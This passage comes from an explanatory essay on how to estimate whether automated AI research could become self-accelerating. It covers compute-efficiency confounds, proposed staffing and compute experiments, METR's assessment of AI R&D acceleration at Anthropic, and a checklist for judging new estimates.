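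Some of this spread comes from having few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be about a 240-million-fold improvement in efficiency. Companies can also raise their test scores by training on whatever the tests measure. And they can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Efficiency estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

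More seriously, the gain from an idea can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and coauthors that compared an older design for language models with the transformer, the design behind current ones. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times that size. Measured efficiency can therefore rise because companies buy more chips, even if nobody has a new idea.

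If training compute also grew 4-fold a year in the invented field, and gains rose with scale as they did in those experiments, scale alone would raise measured efficiency about 1.8-fold a year. Research would account for only the remaining 1.7-fold, and r at equal weights would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Chan and colleagues warn about this confounding, saying that growth in compute biases r upward.

The size of this correction is uncertain. Gundlach and coauthors' experiments were small, and applying their results to the largest models means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. Gains from better data may depend less on scale. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because their companies kept buying more compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different ideas.

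Other corrections raise r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and several assume that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, r in the invented field exceeds 1 even when only compute counts as effort. After weighing both corrections, Ho thought a self-sustaining acceleration was less likely than before but didn't rule it out.

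Fast feedback is another advantage of AI data. The ratio of growth rates gives r only once growth has settled, and in the growth equation half of any departure from steady growth disappears in about:

half-life = log 2 / (λ × growth rate of effort)

With natural logarithms and a λ of 1, this is 16 years for the American economy, where effort grew by 4.3% a year, and six months for a field where effort grows fourfold a year. The steady-growth assumption is therefore easier to defend for AI. But fast feedback lets companies react to results within the year, so yearly data mix the effect of research on progress with the effect of progress on research. Feedback is slower for the largest training runs, which Chan and colleagues report can take three months or more.

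AI companies also keep detailed records of their work, but not all of these records measure research. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic staff showing that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and mid-2026. Like a patent count, this number rises when the thing counted becomes easier to produce. METR (2026) suggested in a July note that AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, and that some of it may be worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. Staff surveys have problems as well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse.

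Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of r. A government deciding whether to make AI companies report on automated research needs to know only whether r could plausibly exceed 1, and the existing estimates show that it could. But a company that wants to automate its research on the grounds that any acceleration would fade would need better estimates than these.

### From human researchers to automated ones

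Even an accurate r for human research might not apply to automated research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI systems need no more computing power than today's. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day by 500,000 tokens for one researcher's working day. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so this would increase the research workforce about a thousandfold or more.

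The data don't show what a thousandfold increase in researchers would do. With no shortage of compute, it would make progress about 16,000 times as fast at the average λ of 1.40 from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, but only 15 times as fast at the λ of 0.39 from the chess program. A λ above 1 is also hard to believe, since most earlier work found diminishing returns to adding researchers.

The forecast of a tenfold speed-up also depends on the separate values of λ and φ, which shared trends can't determine. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, and get 17 months. Halving both values leaves their ratio, r, unchanged, but the same calculation then gives about 32 months.

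Automated researchers may also differ from human ones in ways that a headcount doesn't capture. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case smarter systems would add more than the equations assume. But some problems have to be solved in sequence, and experiments take time no matter how many researchers there are. The standard equation ignores these limits. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked it against growth of a few percent a year, and that in the extreme it implies infinite progress in a finite time.

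### Experiments with staff and compute

Random assignment would deal with simultaneity directly, because managers could no longer give the most chips to the most promising projects. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying staff as well.

A company could run such an experiment with four groups of teams. One keeps its usual resources, one gets twice the staff, one gets twice the compute and one gets twice as much of both. Suppose the first group raises efficiency by 10%, the second by 12% and the third by 14%. If staff and compute combine with a σ of 1, the fourth group should achieve about 10 × 1.2 × 1.4, or 17%. A much larger gain would suggest that staff and compute are complements, and a smaller one would suggest that they replace each other easily.

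The experiment would understate the benefits of extra resources, because teams in one company share code and ideas, so the groups that get the resources would also help those that don't. Results from small models might not hold for large ones, and only a few companies could afford to repeat the experiment at full scale. Doubling a team's size would also provide little evidence about the effect of making it a thousand times larger.

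Cunningham and colleagues list cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The survey would be the easiest to run, but managers may be no better at estimating this than staff are at estimating their own productivity. A company that ranks internal requests for compute could compare projects just above and just below the cut-off for approval, as Howell did with research grants.

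Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish spending shares and growth rates. These data would help even without experiments, and would reveal little about a company's methods. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such data to regulators and outside auditors.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside researchers can learn more if a company gives them access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this kind so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed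 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

That last finding counts against models in which progress simply follows training compute, though compute for experiments could still have mattered. The doubling is less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. As in the older regressions, the choice of method and sample mattered about as much as sampling error.

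Even with an r of 0.8, a jump in research effort speeds up progress for a while, so a faster pace doesn't show that r is above 1.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which fits best. Griliches also worked with confidential company records, but he could publish the coefficients he estimated from them. If AI companies allowed the same, others could test the results without seeing the underlying data.

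More access won't help if the output becomes harder to measure. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Checking an estimate of r

A reader who meets a new estimate of r for AI research can ask:

- What counts as output, the efficiency of training models or of running them? The study should also say at what scale it measured efficiency.
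- What counts as effort, and with what weights? Recalculate r with compute at one-third and at three-quarters of research spending. If the answer crosses 1, the data haven't settled the question.
- Whose research is included? If the inputs come from one company, ask how fast research elsewhere was growing.
- Does the conclusion assume that compute keeps growing? If compute is fixed, an r just above 1 is enough only when σ is above 1 too.
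- Why did the inputs change? A random budget is better evidence than a trend, and a trend is especially weak if investors were paying for progress they already expected.
- Does the claim concern speed as well as direction? Then it needs λ and φ separately, and should show how the date changes with other values.
- How far does the forecast go beyond the data? An estimate from staff numbers that double or triple each year says little about a thousandfold increase.
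- Who could see the evidence? If the company chose what to publish, look for an outside reviewer's description of what it left out.
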